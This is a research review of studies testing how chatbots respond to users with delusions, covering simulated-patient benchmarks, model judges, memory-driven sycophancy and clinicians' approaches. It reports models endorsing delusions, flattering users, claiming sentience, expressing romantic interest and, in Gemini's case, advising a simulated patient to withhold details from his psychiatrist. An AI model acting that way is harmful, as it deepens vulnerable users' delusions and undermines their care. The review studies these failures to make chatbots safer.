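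An AI model created 30 fictional people from the recurring features of 40 reported cases of delusions that a chatbot had reinforced. The cases came from sources such as news stories and court documents. Each fictional person's delusions had one of three themes: that an AI was sentient or godlike, that the person had received a spiritual revelation, or that the person had a special emotional bond with an AI.

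Another model then played each person in two versions of a 16-turn conversation. Both versions opened with the same casual chat. The person's distress then rose on the same schedule, from bad feelings through trouble sleeping or concentrating to thoughts of self-harm or of hurting someone. In one version the person also had the delusion, which became more prominent as the distress grew. Two raters with training in clinical psychology checked a sample of the messages. Their ratings of distress matched the intended levels well, but the raters agreed only moderately with the labels marking which messages were delusional.

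The delusion made a great difference to some models and very little to others:

| Model | Replies that went along with the delusion |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, Claude Haiku 4.5 | Under 5% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 41% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, OLMo-3-7B, Qwen3-30B | 53–61% |

The weaker models were also less likely to direct a distressed person to help if the person was deluded. When the person talked of self-harm or violence, OLMo suggested professional or other support at least once in 66% of conversations without a delusion and 22% of those with one. For Qwen, the rate fell from 37% to 11%. By contrast, GPT-5.5, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Llama-3.3-70B suggested help more often when the person was deluded.

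The weaker models could detect the distress underneath the delusion but often did not act on it. When told to assess the person's distress before replying, the models rated it as at least moderate in nearly all of the final turns, with or without the delusion. In one example, Llama-3.1-8B responded to a disclosure of self-harm with a safety message when the person was only distressed, but when the person gave the self-harm a delusional meaning, it endorsed that meaning.

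Aquilina and colleagues suggest that each delusional premise a model accepts makes it harder for the model to object later. In the delusional conversations, longer runs of acceptance were associated with fewer suggestions of help, whereas in the control conversations they were associated with slightly more. This correlation may not be causal, because a model that is bad at recognising delusions would probably both accept more premises and suggest less help. But it fits Mehta and colleagues' finding, from real chat logs, that a chatbot's delusional messages made its later ones more likely to be delusional.

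The good results for GPT-5.5 and Claude Haiku 4.5 also have limits. None of the 30 people believed that someone was persecuting them, which is one of the most common delusions, and the 16-turn conversations were much shorter than those in many reported cases.

How a person expresses a delusion also affects how chatbots respond. *The Psychogenic Machine* (Au Yeung, Dalmasso and colleagues, 2025) tested eight chatbots on eight pairs of scripted 12-turn conversations. In one conversation of each pair, the user stated the delusion and the harmful plan openly, and in the other the user disguised them as plausible requests. The chatbots gave the disguised versions more support for the delusion, more help with the harmful plan and fewer suggestions to seek outside help. In 51 of the 128 conversations, the chatbot never suggested outside help. A man preparing for a divine mission may well ask only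 how to close his bank account, so tests in which users state their delusions openly are probably easy.

### The public product and the developer interface

Most of these tests did not use the consumer versions of the chatbots, which can add their own instructions, safety filters and memory to the underlying model. SIM-VAIL and *Lost in Delusion* reached the commercial models through a developer interface (API), which lets a program send thousands of messages automatically. Shen and colleagues used the ChatGPT website, but only for single messages.

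In *LLM Spirals of Delusion*, Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues (2026) compared GPT-4o and GPT-5 on the ChatGPT website and through the developer interface. They chose 14 opening messages involving psychosis, mania, conspiracy theories or pseudoscience, and had an AI model continue each conversation as the user for 20 turns. They ran each conversation four times, once with each model on each interface. Research assistants copied every message to and from the website by hand. The team then graded the replies for four bad behaviours, such as reinforcing a delusion, and four good ones, such as pushing back.

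GPT-4o behaved nearly twice as badly through the developer interface as on the website, and it referred the user to outside help 40 times less often. GPT-5 differed less between the two, and it did somewhat worse on the website. Researchers therefore can't correct for the interface by assuming that the website is always safer or always more dangerous.

On the website, GPT-4o showed about three times as much bad behaviour per turn as GPT-5. This is evidence of the improvement that Shen and colleagues did not detect, although GPT-5 still flattered the user nearly once per turn, more often than it pushed back. Both models suggested outside help about equally often, but GPT-5 timed its suggestions better, making more of them as the conversation got worse, while GPT-4o made most of its suggestions near the start.

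A model's behaviour could also change while its name stayed the same. In August 2025, another benchmark, Spiral-Bench, tested GPT-5 through the developer interface with the same 14 openings and recorded roughly ten times as much bad behaviour as good. Kirgis and colleagues found the reverse in October. GPT-4o's results hardly changed between the two dates, which suggests that GPT-5 had changed rather than the test. A published safety score could therefore go out of date within weeks, without any announcement.

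With only 14 conversations for each combination, the exact ratios are uncertain. The simulated user was not always believable. In one conversation it called a crisis line, rode in an ambulance and arrived at hospital, apparently chatting to GPT-5 throughout. GPT-5 responded encouragingly and didn't remark that this was odd.

### How far to trust a model judge

People can't read tens of thousands of replies, so most of these studies used a model judge, an AI model that scores another model's replies. Researchers usually check a judge by comparing its scores with people's. Reese, Haimes and colleagues (2026) did this for psychosis in *Using LLM-as-a-Judge/Jury*. They worked with psychologists and psychiatrists to write seven yes-or-no questions about a reply, such as whether it validates the user's delusion or fails to suggest professional help. Two people answered the questions for 64 replies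 and settled their disagreements, and three AI models then answered the same questions.

The researchers measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which discounts matches that would happen by chance:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the share of answers that match and $p_e$ is the share expected to match by chance. If two raters each answer "yes" half the time, they would agree on 50% of answers by chance, so a kappa of 0.75 means they agree on 87.5%.

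| Who was compared | Kappa |
|---|---|
| The two people with each other | 0.80 |
| Gemini with the people's agreed answers | 0.75 |
| Qwen with the agreed answers | 0.68 |
| Kimi with the agreed answers | 0.56 |
| Majority vote of all three models | 0.74 |

The best judge came close to the level of agreement between the two people, and adding two weaker judges did not improve the result. But the choice of model mattered a lot, so one judge's good record does not mean another will do well.

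Model judges also do better on some questions than on others. In *Lost in Delusion*, the model judge agreed well with people about whether a reply suggested help or confirmed a delusion, but much less well about how empathetic the reply was. People did not agree much with each other about empathy either. Because people can disagree in this way, human grading is not always a reliable standard. The two research assistants who graded each conversation for Kirgis and colleagues agreed less with each other than either did with GPT-5.

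Another risk is that a model favours its own work. Weilnhammer and colleagues used four of the tested chatbots as judges and found that each rated its own replies more leniently than the other judges did. Such a bias could have affected the study's results, because Claude Sonnet 4.5 played the patients and was also rated the safest chatbot. However, the main judge was a different Claude model, and its scores agreed closely with those from OpenAI's GPT-5.2 (a correlation of 0.9). The researchers found no general leniency towards models from the same company.

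Agreement on scores doesn't show that the scoring criteria are right. *The Psychogenic Machine* gives its best possible score to a reply that challenges the delusion. Reese and colleagues count challenging the delusion as a fault, because it may push the user to look for more evidence to support it. The same reply would pass one test and fail the other, even if a judge applied both rules perfectly. These studies agree much more that a chatbot shouldn't endorse the delusion or build on it.

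An older method uses people instead of AI to play the patients. In *Exploring the potential of ChatGPT as a digital advisor*, 20 trainee doctors and psychologists played patients in a crisis and rated ChatGPT's help themselves. They generally scored it above 8 out of 10, but found its replies less appropriate when they played someone with psychosis than someone with depression or adjustment disorder. Clinicians who play patients are not actually ill, but they know from experience what patients say.

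### Which models the results cover

Newer versions have replaced most of the chatbots in these tests. OpenAI has retired GPT-4o and had released at least two newer versions of ChatGPT by the time Shen and colleagues' results appeared in March 2026, according to Psychiatric News Alert. The models in *The Psychogenic Machine* date from 2025 or earlier, as do all nine in SIM-VAIL.

Newer models generally do better in these tests. In *The Psychogenic Machine*, which scores support for delusions from 0 (challenges them) to 2 (amplifies them), GPT-4o averaged 1.08 and GPT-5 averaged 0.42. According to 404 Media, *“AI Psychosis” in Context* (2026) tested much longer conversations and found the highest risk with GPT-4o, Grok and Gemini, and lower risk with the newer GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5. GPT-5.5, the most recent OpenAI model in any of these studies, rarely endorsed a delusion in *Lost in Delusion*.

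OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have all released newer models since. These may well be safer still, but GPT-5's reversal between August and October shows why someone has to test them rather than assume the trend will continue. The older results also have some practical importance, because anyone can download Llama or OLMo and run it for years, or build a companion app on it. The models that failed worst in *Lost in Delusion* will therefore remain available after better ones come out.

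### Experiments on volunteers

Randomised experiments are the most direct way to find out whether better replies make a difference to people. Researchers assign volunteers to different chatbots at random, so the groups should be alike in every other way. Batista and Griffiths ran one such experiment, using a number puzzle.

The largest experiment on ordinary chatbot use enrolled 981 adults for four weeks. Researchers from MIT and OpenAI, led by Cathy Mengying Fang, described it in *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (2025). They assigned participants to use ChatGPT through text, a neutral voice or a more engaging voice, and to talk about personal topics, impersonal topics or whatever they liked. They measured loneliness, time spent with other people, emotional dependence on the chatbot and problematic use.

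The type of chatbot had modest and mixed effects. Voice seemed better than text at first, but the advantage shrank among heavy users. People assigned personal topics ended up slightly lonelier than those free to choose their topics, but tended to be less dependent on the chatbot. Most consistently, people who used the chatbot more each day were lonelier, more dependent on it and less sociable at the end.

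That pattern is also the hardest to explain from the experiment, because Fang and colleagues randomly assigned the voice and the topic, but people largely decided for themselves how long to talk. Lonely people may have talked more. Everyone in the study used a chatbot, so the experiment can't show whether they would have been better off without one.

*Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), a preprint by Myra Cheng and colleagues, reports two experiments on the effects of a chatbot's agreement, with 1,604 participants in total. In one, participants discussed a conflict from their own lives with a chatbot that either took their side or did not. Those with the agreeable chatbot became surer that they were in the right and less willing to repair the relationship. They also rated its replies as better, trusted it more and were more willing to use it again.

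This is good evidence that a chatbot's agreement can change what people believe about their own lives, and it is closer to psychiatry than a number puzzle is. A man who is sure that his sister owes him an apology has something in common with a man who is sure that she is poisoning him. But the first man may well change his mind after talking to her, and the experiment can't show whether flattery could produce a belief that would persist after such a conversation. Participants also preferred the agreeable chatbot, which supports the account of how sycophancy arises in training.

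Unlike general-purpose chatbots, Dartmouth College's Therabot was built to treat mental illness. *Randomized Trial of a Generative AI Chatbot for Mental Health Treatment* (2025), by Michael Heinz and colleagues, reports a trial of 210 adults with significant symptoms of depression or generalised anxiety, or at high risk of an eating disorder. Half used Therabot for four weeks, and the rest went on a waiting list. Average symptoms in the Therabot group fell by 51% for depression, 31% for anxiety and 19% for concerns about weight and body image, all larger improvements than in the waiting-list group.

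The trial shows that people with psychiatric symptoms can make real improvements while using an AI chatbot, but not that they would do so with ChatGPT. Clinicians helped write the conversations used to train Therabot, and staff monitored its messages and contacted participants when there were problems, such as a mention of suicide. ChatGPT users have no such team. People on a waiting list also know they aren't being treated, which tends to make any treatment look better by comparison.

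None of these trials tested a general-purpose chatbot in people with psychosis or mania. Other research seems to have the same gap, since the only experiment on psychosis in *A scoping review on the mental health harms of LLM-based chatbots* used invented users. Aquilina and colleagues say that finding out whether such replies worsen psychosis would require a clinically supervised prospective study, which follows real people from the start.

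It would be unethical to give patients a chatbot designed to agree with their delusions. But many patients already use ordinary chatbots, and researchers could ethically try to make that use safer. A clinic could, for example, offer a randomly chosen half of these patients help changing their chatbot's settings, then compare relapses, sleep and missed medication in the two groups over the following year.

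## What long conversations and stored memories do to replies

The first version of ChatGPT could take in only about 3,000 words of a conversation, so after a handful of exchanges it was replying without access to the beginning. GPT-4o could take in roughly thirty times as much. In *“AI Psychosis” in Context*, Luke Nicholls and colleagues argue that AI-associated delusions could not have taken their present form without this change. A chatbot limited to the last few pages of a conversation can't keep up a shared story for weeks.

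More history could make replies better or worse. It may contain warning signs that a single message lacks, such as three nights without sleep. But it also contains the chatbot's own earlier replies, and Mehta and colleagues found in real chat logs that delusional replies tend to lead to more. Most controlled tests stop within 20 turns, too early to show which effect is stronger.

### Old conversations, new replies

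*DelusionEval* (Moore, Mock and colleagues, 2026) used the donated chat logs to test how newer models would have replied. The test used 589 conversation excerpts from 18 people, each up to 20 messages long.

A model first receives the user's opening message and writes a reply, which the researchers score and then discard. Next it receives the opening message, the reply the original chatbot (usually GPT-4o) gave at the time, and the user's second message, and so on to the end of the stretch. Every model therefore answers the same history, but a good reply can't make the rest of the conversation safer, as it might in real life.

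GPT-5.1 checked the replies for 16 behaviours, using the definitions from the earlier study of the logs. On messages that people had already labelled, its label matched the majority label about 80% of the time.

| What the reply did | GPT-4o | GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|
| Endorsed a delusion | 36.7% | 1.2% |
| Gave the user or the chat grand significance | 45.1% | 6.7% |
| Claimed or implied that it was sentient | 45.4% | 13.9% |
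| Expressed romantic interest | 50.0% | 21.1% |
| Praised the user or endorsed their views | 88.6% | 61.7% |
| Encouraged or assisted self-harm | 3.0% | 0.0% |
| Discouraged self-harm | 30.0% | 70.0% |
| Discouraged violence | 7.2% | 51.0% |

These rates describe bad moments rather than typical use, because the researchers chose stretches of conversation in which the original chatbot had shown the behaviour in question. The figures for self-harm come from six people at most, and those for violence from four. But both models answered the same messages, so they can be compared, and GPT-5.4 almost never endorsed a delusion. It did less well with attachment. When one user reminded it of their promise to make it feel things, it replied that the user had succeeded.

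Models from other companies also varied. Claude Opus 4.7 endorsed delusions in 12% of replies, Gemini 3.1 Pro in 32% and Grok 4.20 in 62%. A larger model was not always safer than a smaller one from the same company. Opus 4.7 expressed romantic interest in 31% of replies, compared with 11% for the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5.

### Adding hundreds of earlier messages

Moore and colleagues tested the effect of a longer history by rerunning GPT-5.4 with up to 400 earlier messages from the same conversation placed before each stretch of conversation. Among replies to users who had expressed suicidal thoughts, the share that failed to discourage self-harm rose from 30.0% without the extra messages to 41.1% with 350 of them. GPT-5.4 also discouraged violence less often and showed more delusional behaviour, a category that includes endorsing delusions, claims of sentience and mystical talk.

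One possible reason is imitation. A longer history contains more of the original chatbot's bad replies, and GPT-5.4 may simply have continued in the same style. The researchers tried to separate this from the effect of length with a regression:

$$y = \alpha + \beta_d\,\frac{N}{100} + \beta_p\,\frac{p}{0.1} + \varepsilon$$

Here $y$ is 1 if the new reply shows a given behaviour and 0 if it doesn't, $N$ is the number of added messages, and $p$ is the share of the chatbot's earlier replies that already showed the behaviour. The coefficient $\beta_d$ is the effect of 100 more messages when that share stays the same. For example, one history might contain 40 chatbot replies, 10 of which claim sentience, and another might contain 200, 50 of which do. The share is 25% in both, so any remaining difference counts as an effect of length in the regression.

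By this measure, each extra 100 messages raised romantic and other relationship behaviour by about 6 percentage points and delusional behaviour by about 4, and lowered the rate of discouraging harm by about 4. Length had no clear effect on flattery or on helping with harm.

The control is only partial. The second history in the example has the same share of bad replies as the first but five times as many of them, and safety researchers have found that a model is more likely to copy a behaviour when its input contains more examples of it. The regression also doesn't account for what the user wrote, which may have become more extreme too. The team could add 350 messages only where a conversation had that many, so the 41.1% comes from a different mix of conversations than the 30.0%. The result is good evidence that GPT-5.4 did worse deep into these conversations, but weaker evidence that length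 itself was the reason.

### Models that grew more careful

Nicholls and colleagues found that some models improve with history. Over 116 turns on the ChatGPT website, a researcher played Lee, a depressed and withdrawn man who comes to believe that reality is a computer simulation. By the end, GPT-5 had taken the name Anima, claimed to be becoming conscious and was helping Lee keep a log of evidence.

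The team gave this transcript to five models as if it were their own conversation, then added a test message, such as one in which Lee proposes to stop his psychiatric medication. Each model answered 12 of these messages once with no history, once with the first 50 turns and once with all 116. It answered four more with the full history only. People who did not know which model had written a reply rated it from 0 to 3 for risky and safe behaviour.

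GPT-4o's average risk score rose from 0.77 with no history to 1.50 with 50 turns of history and 2.12 with the full transcript. Gemini 3 Pro's rose from 0.90 to 2.08. Grok 4.1 Fast already scored 1.65 with no history, so it had less room to get worse. The other two models became more careful. GPT-5.2's safety score rose from 1.71 to 2.71 with 50 turns and then levelled off, while Claude Opus 4.5's rose from 1.96 to 2.79, then fell to 2.47 with the full transcript.

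GPT-5.2's replies show how history can help. With no history, the model responded to Lee's request for ways to test the simulation by offering some perceptual tests, as if he were curious about philosophy. After 50 turns, it refused the same request and told him that his interpretations were becoming fixed and could put him at risk. In another reply, it quoted his earlier remark that the chatbot was the only part of reality he was still certain of, and called this a red flag.

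Gemini used the same history to give advice that treated the delusion as true. It urged Lee to stay on his medication, but argued that this would protect his ability to catalogue glitches in the simulation. It also advised him not to tell his psychiatrist the details of his "Awakening". When the researchers revealed that the conversation was a test, Gemini wrote that it had failed to respond to signs of a mental health crisis. It could identify those signs when asked directly, but it hadn't acted on them to protect Lee during the role-play.

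The study used only one invented man and, in nearly every case, one reply per test message. The researchers generated five more replies for each of two cases, and these mostly agreed with the originals. They used the developer interface, and Kirgis and colleagues found that the same model can behave quite differently on the public website.

GPT-5.2 grew safer with history in this study, but its successor GPT-5.4 grew less safe in DelusionEval. Safety may rise with the first messages of history and then fall as more are added, with the two studies measuring different parts of that range. Nicholls and colleagues began with no history, so the first 50 turns gave the model a lot of information about Lee. In DelusionEval the model usually had several messages before the researchers added any, and the hundreds they added may have contained little new information and many more bad examples. Claude's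 slip between 50 and 116 turns would fit this explanation, but nobody has tested one model across the whole range. Lee's transcript may also have been easier to recognize as illness than real people's logs, which mix topics such as lunch, poems and prophecy.

### How soon replies treat the user as ill

In both of those studies the conversation was already well under way. Sterna, Dudzic and colleagues (*How LLMs Respond to Escalating Delusions*, 2026) started at the beginning and recorded when each model's replies first treated the user as possibly ill. They sent 15 models the same 30 messages, one for each day of an imaginary month. On day 1 the user is stressed by remote work and asks whether companies track his data. By day 13 he suspects that his friends, coworkers and family are all being influenced by targeted content. By the end of the month his suspicions have grown into psychotic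 ideas that include the chatbot itself.

Four psychology students rated every reply. The table gives the results for 11 of the models:

| Model | First treated the user as possibly ill | Did so consistently | First advised a break from the chatbot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | Day 3 | Day 5 | Day 3 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Day 5 | Day 10 | Day 7 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Day 6 | Day 9 | Day 7 |
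| GPT-5.1 Instant | Day 7 | Day 21 | Never |
| GPT-5.1 Thinking | Day 14 | Day 24 | Never |
| GPT-4o | Day 22 | Day 25 | Day 28 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Day 26 | Never | Day 29 |
| Claude Sonnet 4, DeepSeek-V3, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro | Never | Never | Never |

Sterna and colleagues describe four trajectories, each of which could cause a different kind of harm. Claude Haiku 4.5 began treating the user's worries as signs of illness too early. On day 3, the user had said only that he slept badly, kept thinking about being watched through his devices, and wanted to know what corporations could do. Many healthy people have had nights like that, and a healthy person who is told he needs professional help may stop confiding in anyone.

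The two GPT-5.1 models began to treat the user as ill but kept presenting themselves as his helper. The researchers count this as a failure because the chatbot was part of his delusion. That judgement is reasonable, although a user who trusts nobody else might lose his only source of sensible advice if he took a break from the chatbot.

A third group, including GPT-4o and Gemini 3.1 Pro, took three weeks or more to respond to the signs. The last four models never did. As the user got worse, their replies became more emotionally supportive and offered more psychological interpretation, but didn't challenge his beliefs. Claude Opus 4.5 and Sonnet 4.5 don't fit any of the four trajectories. They changed their approach within a week and kept to the new one.

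The study can't isolate the effect of conversation context, because the messages became more alarming as the history grew. A model that ignored everything before the latest message might still have changed its approach around day 22. Each model also went through the script only once, and the user's messages didn't change in response to the chatbot's replies. The study is most useful for measuring how long a chatbot takes to respond to warning signs, because a delusion can become more fixed during a three-week delay.

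### How a suspicion becomes a note

In all three studies, the model read the conversation itself. With stored memory, its reply depends on what software has saved and selected. *MemSyco-Bench* (Xiang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) divides this process into steps. In extraction, a language model reads past chats and writes short notes about the user. In retrieval, the software looks for notes related to the user's new question. It then inserts them into the text the chatbot reads before answering.

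*PersistBench* (Pulipaka, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports that ChatGPT can write notes after each turn, while Claude writes them at the end of a session. Instructions that users have extracted from the main chatbots suggest that these products usually skip the search and insert a fixed set of notes at the start of every conversation.

An invented example shows what can go wrong. In March, a woman tells a chatbot that her neighbours have been putting something in her water, which has tasted metallic since they moved in. The chatbot replies that old pipes are a much more likely cause and that the water company can test for metals. She isn't persuaded and closes the chat. The product saves a note: "Neighbours are contaminating her tap water. Metallic taste since they moved in."

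The note leaves out the chatbot's doubts and the words "she believes". Five weeks later she opens a new chat and asks what could be causing her stomach cramps. She doesn't mention the neighbours. The software inserts the note into the chat, and the chatbot replies that, since her neighbours have contaminated her water, poisoning is a possible cause and she should stop drinking from the tap.

To her, this looks like a second opinion that agrees with her. Under Chandra and colleagues' model, if she was 60% sure and counts the reply as one more supporting fact, she is now 69% sure. It should carry no weight, because its only source was her own message in March. The product may then save another note, that contaminated water could be causing her cramps, and the chatbot will have two notes to draw on for its next reply.

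Xiang and colleagues showed that a single false memory can lead a model to answer factual questions wrongly. They asked models neutral questions, then asked them again after adding a natural-sounding memory that pointed to a wrong answer. One such memory was that the user had learned at school that the Great Wall is visible from space. Adding the false memory raised the share of DeepSeek-V4-Flash's answers that matched the misleading clue from 24.3% to 52.3%.

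### Notes that lose the correction

Bensal, Magnuson and colleagues (2026), in *Recalling Too Well*, examined what is lost when software condenses a conversation. They generated chats in which a user argues for a mistaken view on a scientific, medical or moral question. They then asked a model the question, giving it either the full chat or a commercial memory system's notes on it. They measured how often a model that answered correctly on its own switched to the user's wrong answer.

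The effect was small for questions about science and medicine, where GPT-5.2 switched its answer on 1.1% of questions with the full chat and 2.6–3.7% with notes. On moral questions, it switched on 5.7% with the full chat, but on 41.2% with notes from Mem0, 34.3% with notes from MemOS and 18.1% with notes from Zep. The full chat contained much more of the user's argument than the notes did, yet the models switched to the user's view far less often when they read it.

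The full chat also included the chatbot's replies, but Mem0 took its notes mostly from the user's messages. It therefore made almost no difference whether the chatbot had supported the user's mistake (43.7% switched) or criticised it (42.1%). Zep kept more of what the chatbot had said, and with Zep, criticism reduced the switching rate from 24.8% to 15.7%.

Bensal and colleagues then tried three repairs on Mem0, using the moral questions:

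| What the model received | Switched to the user's wrong answer |
|---|---|
| Mem0's usual notes | 41.0% |
| The usual notes, with a warning that they might be opinions or mistakes | 26.5% |
| Notes drawn from both sides of the chat | 20.3% |
| A prose summary of both sides | 12.8% |
| The full chat | 6.1% |

Including the chatbot's messages in the notes halved the problem, and summaries reduced it further. Neither made the model worse at recalling facts from long conversations. But the researchers don't regard either fix as ready for use. To get Mem0 to take notes on the chatbot's messages, they relabelled those messages as the user's, and the resulting notes often recorded the mistake and its correction together, as one confused opinion held by the user. New summaries could not update earlier ones, so contradictions would build up over months.

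The model was best protected when the user accepted the correction, which cut Mem0's rate from 42.1% to 6.9%. A person with a delusion is unlikely to accept such a correction.

### Notes that only describe the user

Memory can increase agreement even when the stored notes are unrelated to the question. For *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*, Jain, Park and colleagues (2026) had 38 American students use a chatbot for two weeks, asking whatever they normally would. The researchers then took ten posts about personal conflicts from a Reddit forum whose members had judged each writer to be in the wrong, and asked five models for advice on each conflict. The models answered with no history, with a student's real chats, or with a short profile of the student that software had generated from those chats. A reply counted as sycophantic if it didn't even hint that the user had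 done something wrong.

| Model | Sycophantic replies with no history | Change with real chats | Change with a memory profile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30% | +12 points | +45 points |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 36% | +2 points | +33 points |
| GPT-4.1 Mini | 73% | +4 points | +16 points |
| Llama 4 Scout | 61% | +25 points | No clear change |
| GPT-5.1 | 41% | No clear change | No clear change |

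For three of the five models, a short profile raised sycophancy much more than the conversations it came from. But the profile came with an instruction to personalise the answer, and Jain and colleagues suspect that this instruction mattered more than the information about the student. If so, a company could reduce the effect by rewording the instruction. Jain and colleagues also tested unrelated conversations of the same length, which raised sycophancy by 15 points in Llama and 9 in Gemini. Some of the effect of real chats may therefore come from having any long text before the question.

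GPT-5.1 shows that the increase isn't inevitable. The researchers had no access to the memory features of commercial products, so they built the profiles themselves. The commercial features may work better or worse.

### Filtering out the wrong notes

PersistBench reports the most alarming result of these studies. Pulipaka and colleagues gave 18 models notes about an invented user, then asked neutral questions to which one of the user's beliefs seemed relevant. The median model deferred to the user's beliefs on about 97% of the questions, which counted as a failure. GPT-5.2 did best and still failed on 59%.

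Two features of the test push these numbers up. The researchers searched for combinations of notes and questions that made models fail, and kept those that did. They also generated three replies to each question and counted a failure if any was bad. If each reply has a 69% chance of being bad, and the three are independent, the chance of at least one bad reply is $1 - 0.31^3$, or 97%. The results show that models are easy to mislead with the right notes, but not how often this happens to ordinary users. But failures fell substantially when the researchers removed the notes, so memory contributed to them.

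The attempted fixes may matter more for psychiatry. When the software inserted only notes that closely resembled the question, the average failure rate on the sycophancy questions fell from 88% to 14%, but on a separate set of questions that needed a note, it rose from 20% to 97%. A filter this strict might keep out the note about poisoned water, but it would probably also keep out "has bipolar disorder" when the user asks at two in the morning about registering a company. Having a second model choose the notes hardly reduced sycophancy. Telling the chatbot to sort notes by relevance and never to treat the user's beliefs as facts gave the best balance between the two failure rates.

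Stored notes can also distort replies to unrelated questions. For the median model, this happened on 53% of the questions designed to test for it. Someone who has told a chatbot about a psychiatric diagnosis might therefore ask about a dispute with a landlord and get a reply about managing symptoms.

### Whether memory feeds delusions

The idea that stored memory makes replies to people with delusions more agreeable is an inference from separate studies. The studies of delusional conversations did not test stored memory, and the studies of stored memory used trivia, exam questions, moral dilemmas and everyday advice.

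The effect could be weaker with psychiatric content. A note that someone's neighbours are poisoning her is stranger than a dubious moral opinion, and newer models may have learned to respond to it cautiously. With a model like GPT-5.2, a note could even supply a warning sign that the latest message lacks, as Lee's transcript did.

It could also be stronger, partly because users with delusions don't take their claims back. OpenAI's rule about health details may make this worse, since it could keep a diagnosis out of memory but allow the note about the neighbours, which reads like a fact about where someone lives.

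Some users and relatives blame memory, including the two husbands in Harrison Dupré's report. Continuity also mattered to the chat-log donor who kept pasting a ritual message into new conversations. These accounts show that memory can become part of a delusional relationship with a chatbot, but not that the relationship would have faded without it. Nicholls and colleagues point to another change in the same period, the OpenAI updates that made GPT-4o more sycophantic. Reports of delusions were infrequent for about a year after the model came out and became common after those updates.

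In DelusionEval, Moore and colleagues ran GPT-4o again on the donated conversations, and it showed delusional behaviour in 50% of its replies, compared with 86% in the original transcripts. They suggest that the original chats may have included things their test left out, such as memory from other conversations. But most of the gap probably arose because they picked those stretches for the original chatbot's bad behaviour, and repeating anything picked for being extreme tends to give a milder result.

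Researchers could test this directly without recruiting new patients. They could replay the donated conversations with and without the notes that a memory system makes from each person's earlier chats, then compare the replies.

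## Replies that check reality without agreeing or attacking

Even when a chatbot can recognise a delusion, it isn't obvious how it should respond. Gemini could list the warning signs in Lee's transcript when asked directly, yet it had advised him as though the simulation were real. Clinicians have argued for decades about what to say to a deluded patient. Developers now borrow clinicians' advice to sympathise with the fear without confirming the belief, and to look at the evidence with the person.

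### What clinicians say to a deluded patient

Turkington and Siddle (1998), in *Cognitive therapy for the treatment of delusions*, describe the therapist as keeping a difficult balance between confrontation and collusion, which means going along with a delusion as if it were true. The therapist and patient behave like two researchers testing a hypothesis. If a man says his neighbours are spying on him, the therapist might agree that this is one possible explanation and ask whether there could be another. The therapist first asks about peripheral details, such as how that sort of surveillance would work, and asks questions that expose a contradiction only much later, once the patient has started to have doubts.

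One example is David, a former accountant who had believed for more than 20 years that the Mafia was watching him. He thought passing cars made U-turns or flashed their lights to signal where he was. He and a nurse looked out for such cars together, without anyone telling him his belief was false. He found that there were few and that most had an ordinary explanation. His confidence in the Mafia theory began to fall, and he agreed for the first time to take an antipsychotic. Six years later, he showed no sign of the delusions.

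Turkington and Siddle leave open whether the conversations or the medication made David's delusion fade. He also became depressed as it faded, apparently because it had given his life meaning. Hospital staff noticed and treated the depression, which a chatbot could not have done.

For *How do psychiatrists address delusions in first meetings in acute care?* (2014), Zangrilli, Ducci and colleagues recorded five psychiatrists in Rome meeting 14 newly admitted patients. Most often the psychiatrists asked what the patient believed and why (127 of the 296 coded remarks). They also asked how the patient felt and what the patient was doing because of the belief. The answers could reveal problems more urgent than the delusion itself. One patient who believed that worms were eating their body had been putting hydrochloric acid on their skin. Another slept in a cupboard or on a chair because "those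 people" had broken the bed.

### Whether contradiction backfires

The same psychiatrists challenged delusions in 76 remarks and suggested other explanations in 41. Some patients responded to a challenge, or even to a suggested alternative, by defending the belief. When a psychiatrist asked one patient whether there was the slightest chance of a mistake, the patient answered, "I am not wrong at all". Zangrilli and colleagues did not measure how convinced the patients were afterwards, so the recordings show that contradiction can start an argument but not whether it strengthens a delusion.

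The other evidence is also inconclusive. Turkington and Siddle cite a 1978 study that found collaboration more effective than confrontation, but they say that nobody had yet properly tested cognitive therapy for delusions alone. Mehta and colleagues note only that contradiction is often ineffective. *Recognition and Resistance in Early Psychotherapeutic Encounters* (2026) reports that people who resist direction tend to do better in less directive therapy, but this finding is about psychotherapy in general.

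There may be a more practical reason to avoid an argument. *Addressing Delusions in Women and Men with Delusional Disorder*, a 2020 review, suggests that how a psychiatrist handles delusions in the first consultation may affect whether the patient accepts treatment.

Some psychiatrists have defended confrontation. *Delusions*, a 1982 article in the *American Journal of Psychiatry*, argues that patients are less certain than their doctors assume and that confronting them with reality may sometimes help. It suggests considering how firmly the patient holds the belief, how far the belief has developed, how understandable it is given the patient's life, and the diagnosis. Researchers writing in *Psychiatric Times* also suggest that most deluded patients may have at least one reason for doubt before any therapist encourages it.

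Many clinicians worry that even a sympathetic discussion of a delusion will make it worse. *The Effect of an Educating versus Normalizing Approach on Treatment Motivation* (2013) calls the question of how best to talk about delusions "controversial".

There is better evidence that a full course of therapy can help. Medicom, which reports on medical conferences, describes a trial in which 130 patients with persistent persecutory delusions received either the Feeling Safe programme or befriending from the same psychologists. After about 20 sessions over six months, 50.8% of the Feeling Safe group had recovered from their delusions, compared with 34.9% of the befriending group. That difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.067), but significantly more of the Feeling Safe group had their delusions halve in severity.

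About half the patients still had the delusion after six months with a trained psychologist, so a well-worded chatbot reply is very unlikely to remove one. It could more realistically avoid strengthening the belief, deal with immediate dangers, and leave the person willing to talk to somebody else.

### One message and three replies

Suppose the woman who suspects her neighbours writes: "The water tastes of metal again. They've got into the pipe. I've been up two nights listening for them and I've stopped drinking."

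An agreeing chatbot might reply, "That sounds terrifying, and you're right to trust your instincts. Write down every time you hear them." This comforts her, but it also supports her belief that the neighbours are guilty and gives her a reason to stay up for a third night.

A chatbot that contradicts her might reply, "Your neighbours are not poisoning you. This is a delusion and you need a psychiatrist." This may well be right, but the chatbot can't check what is in her water, and its reply ignores that she has stopped drinking. She could easily decide that the chatbot is on the neighbours' side. If her pipes are corroding, the reply also dismisses a real problem.

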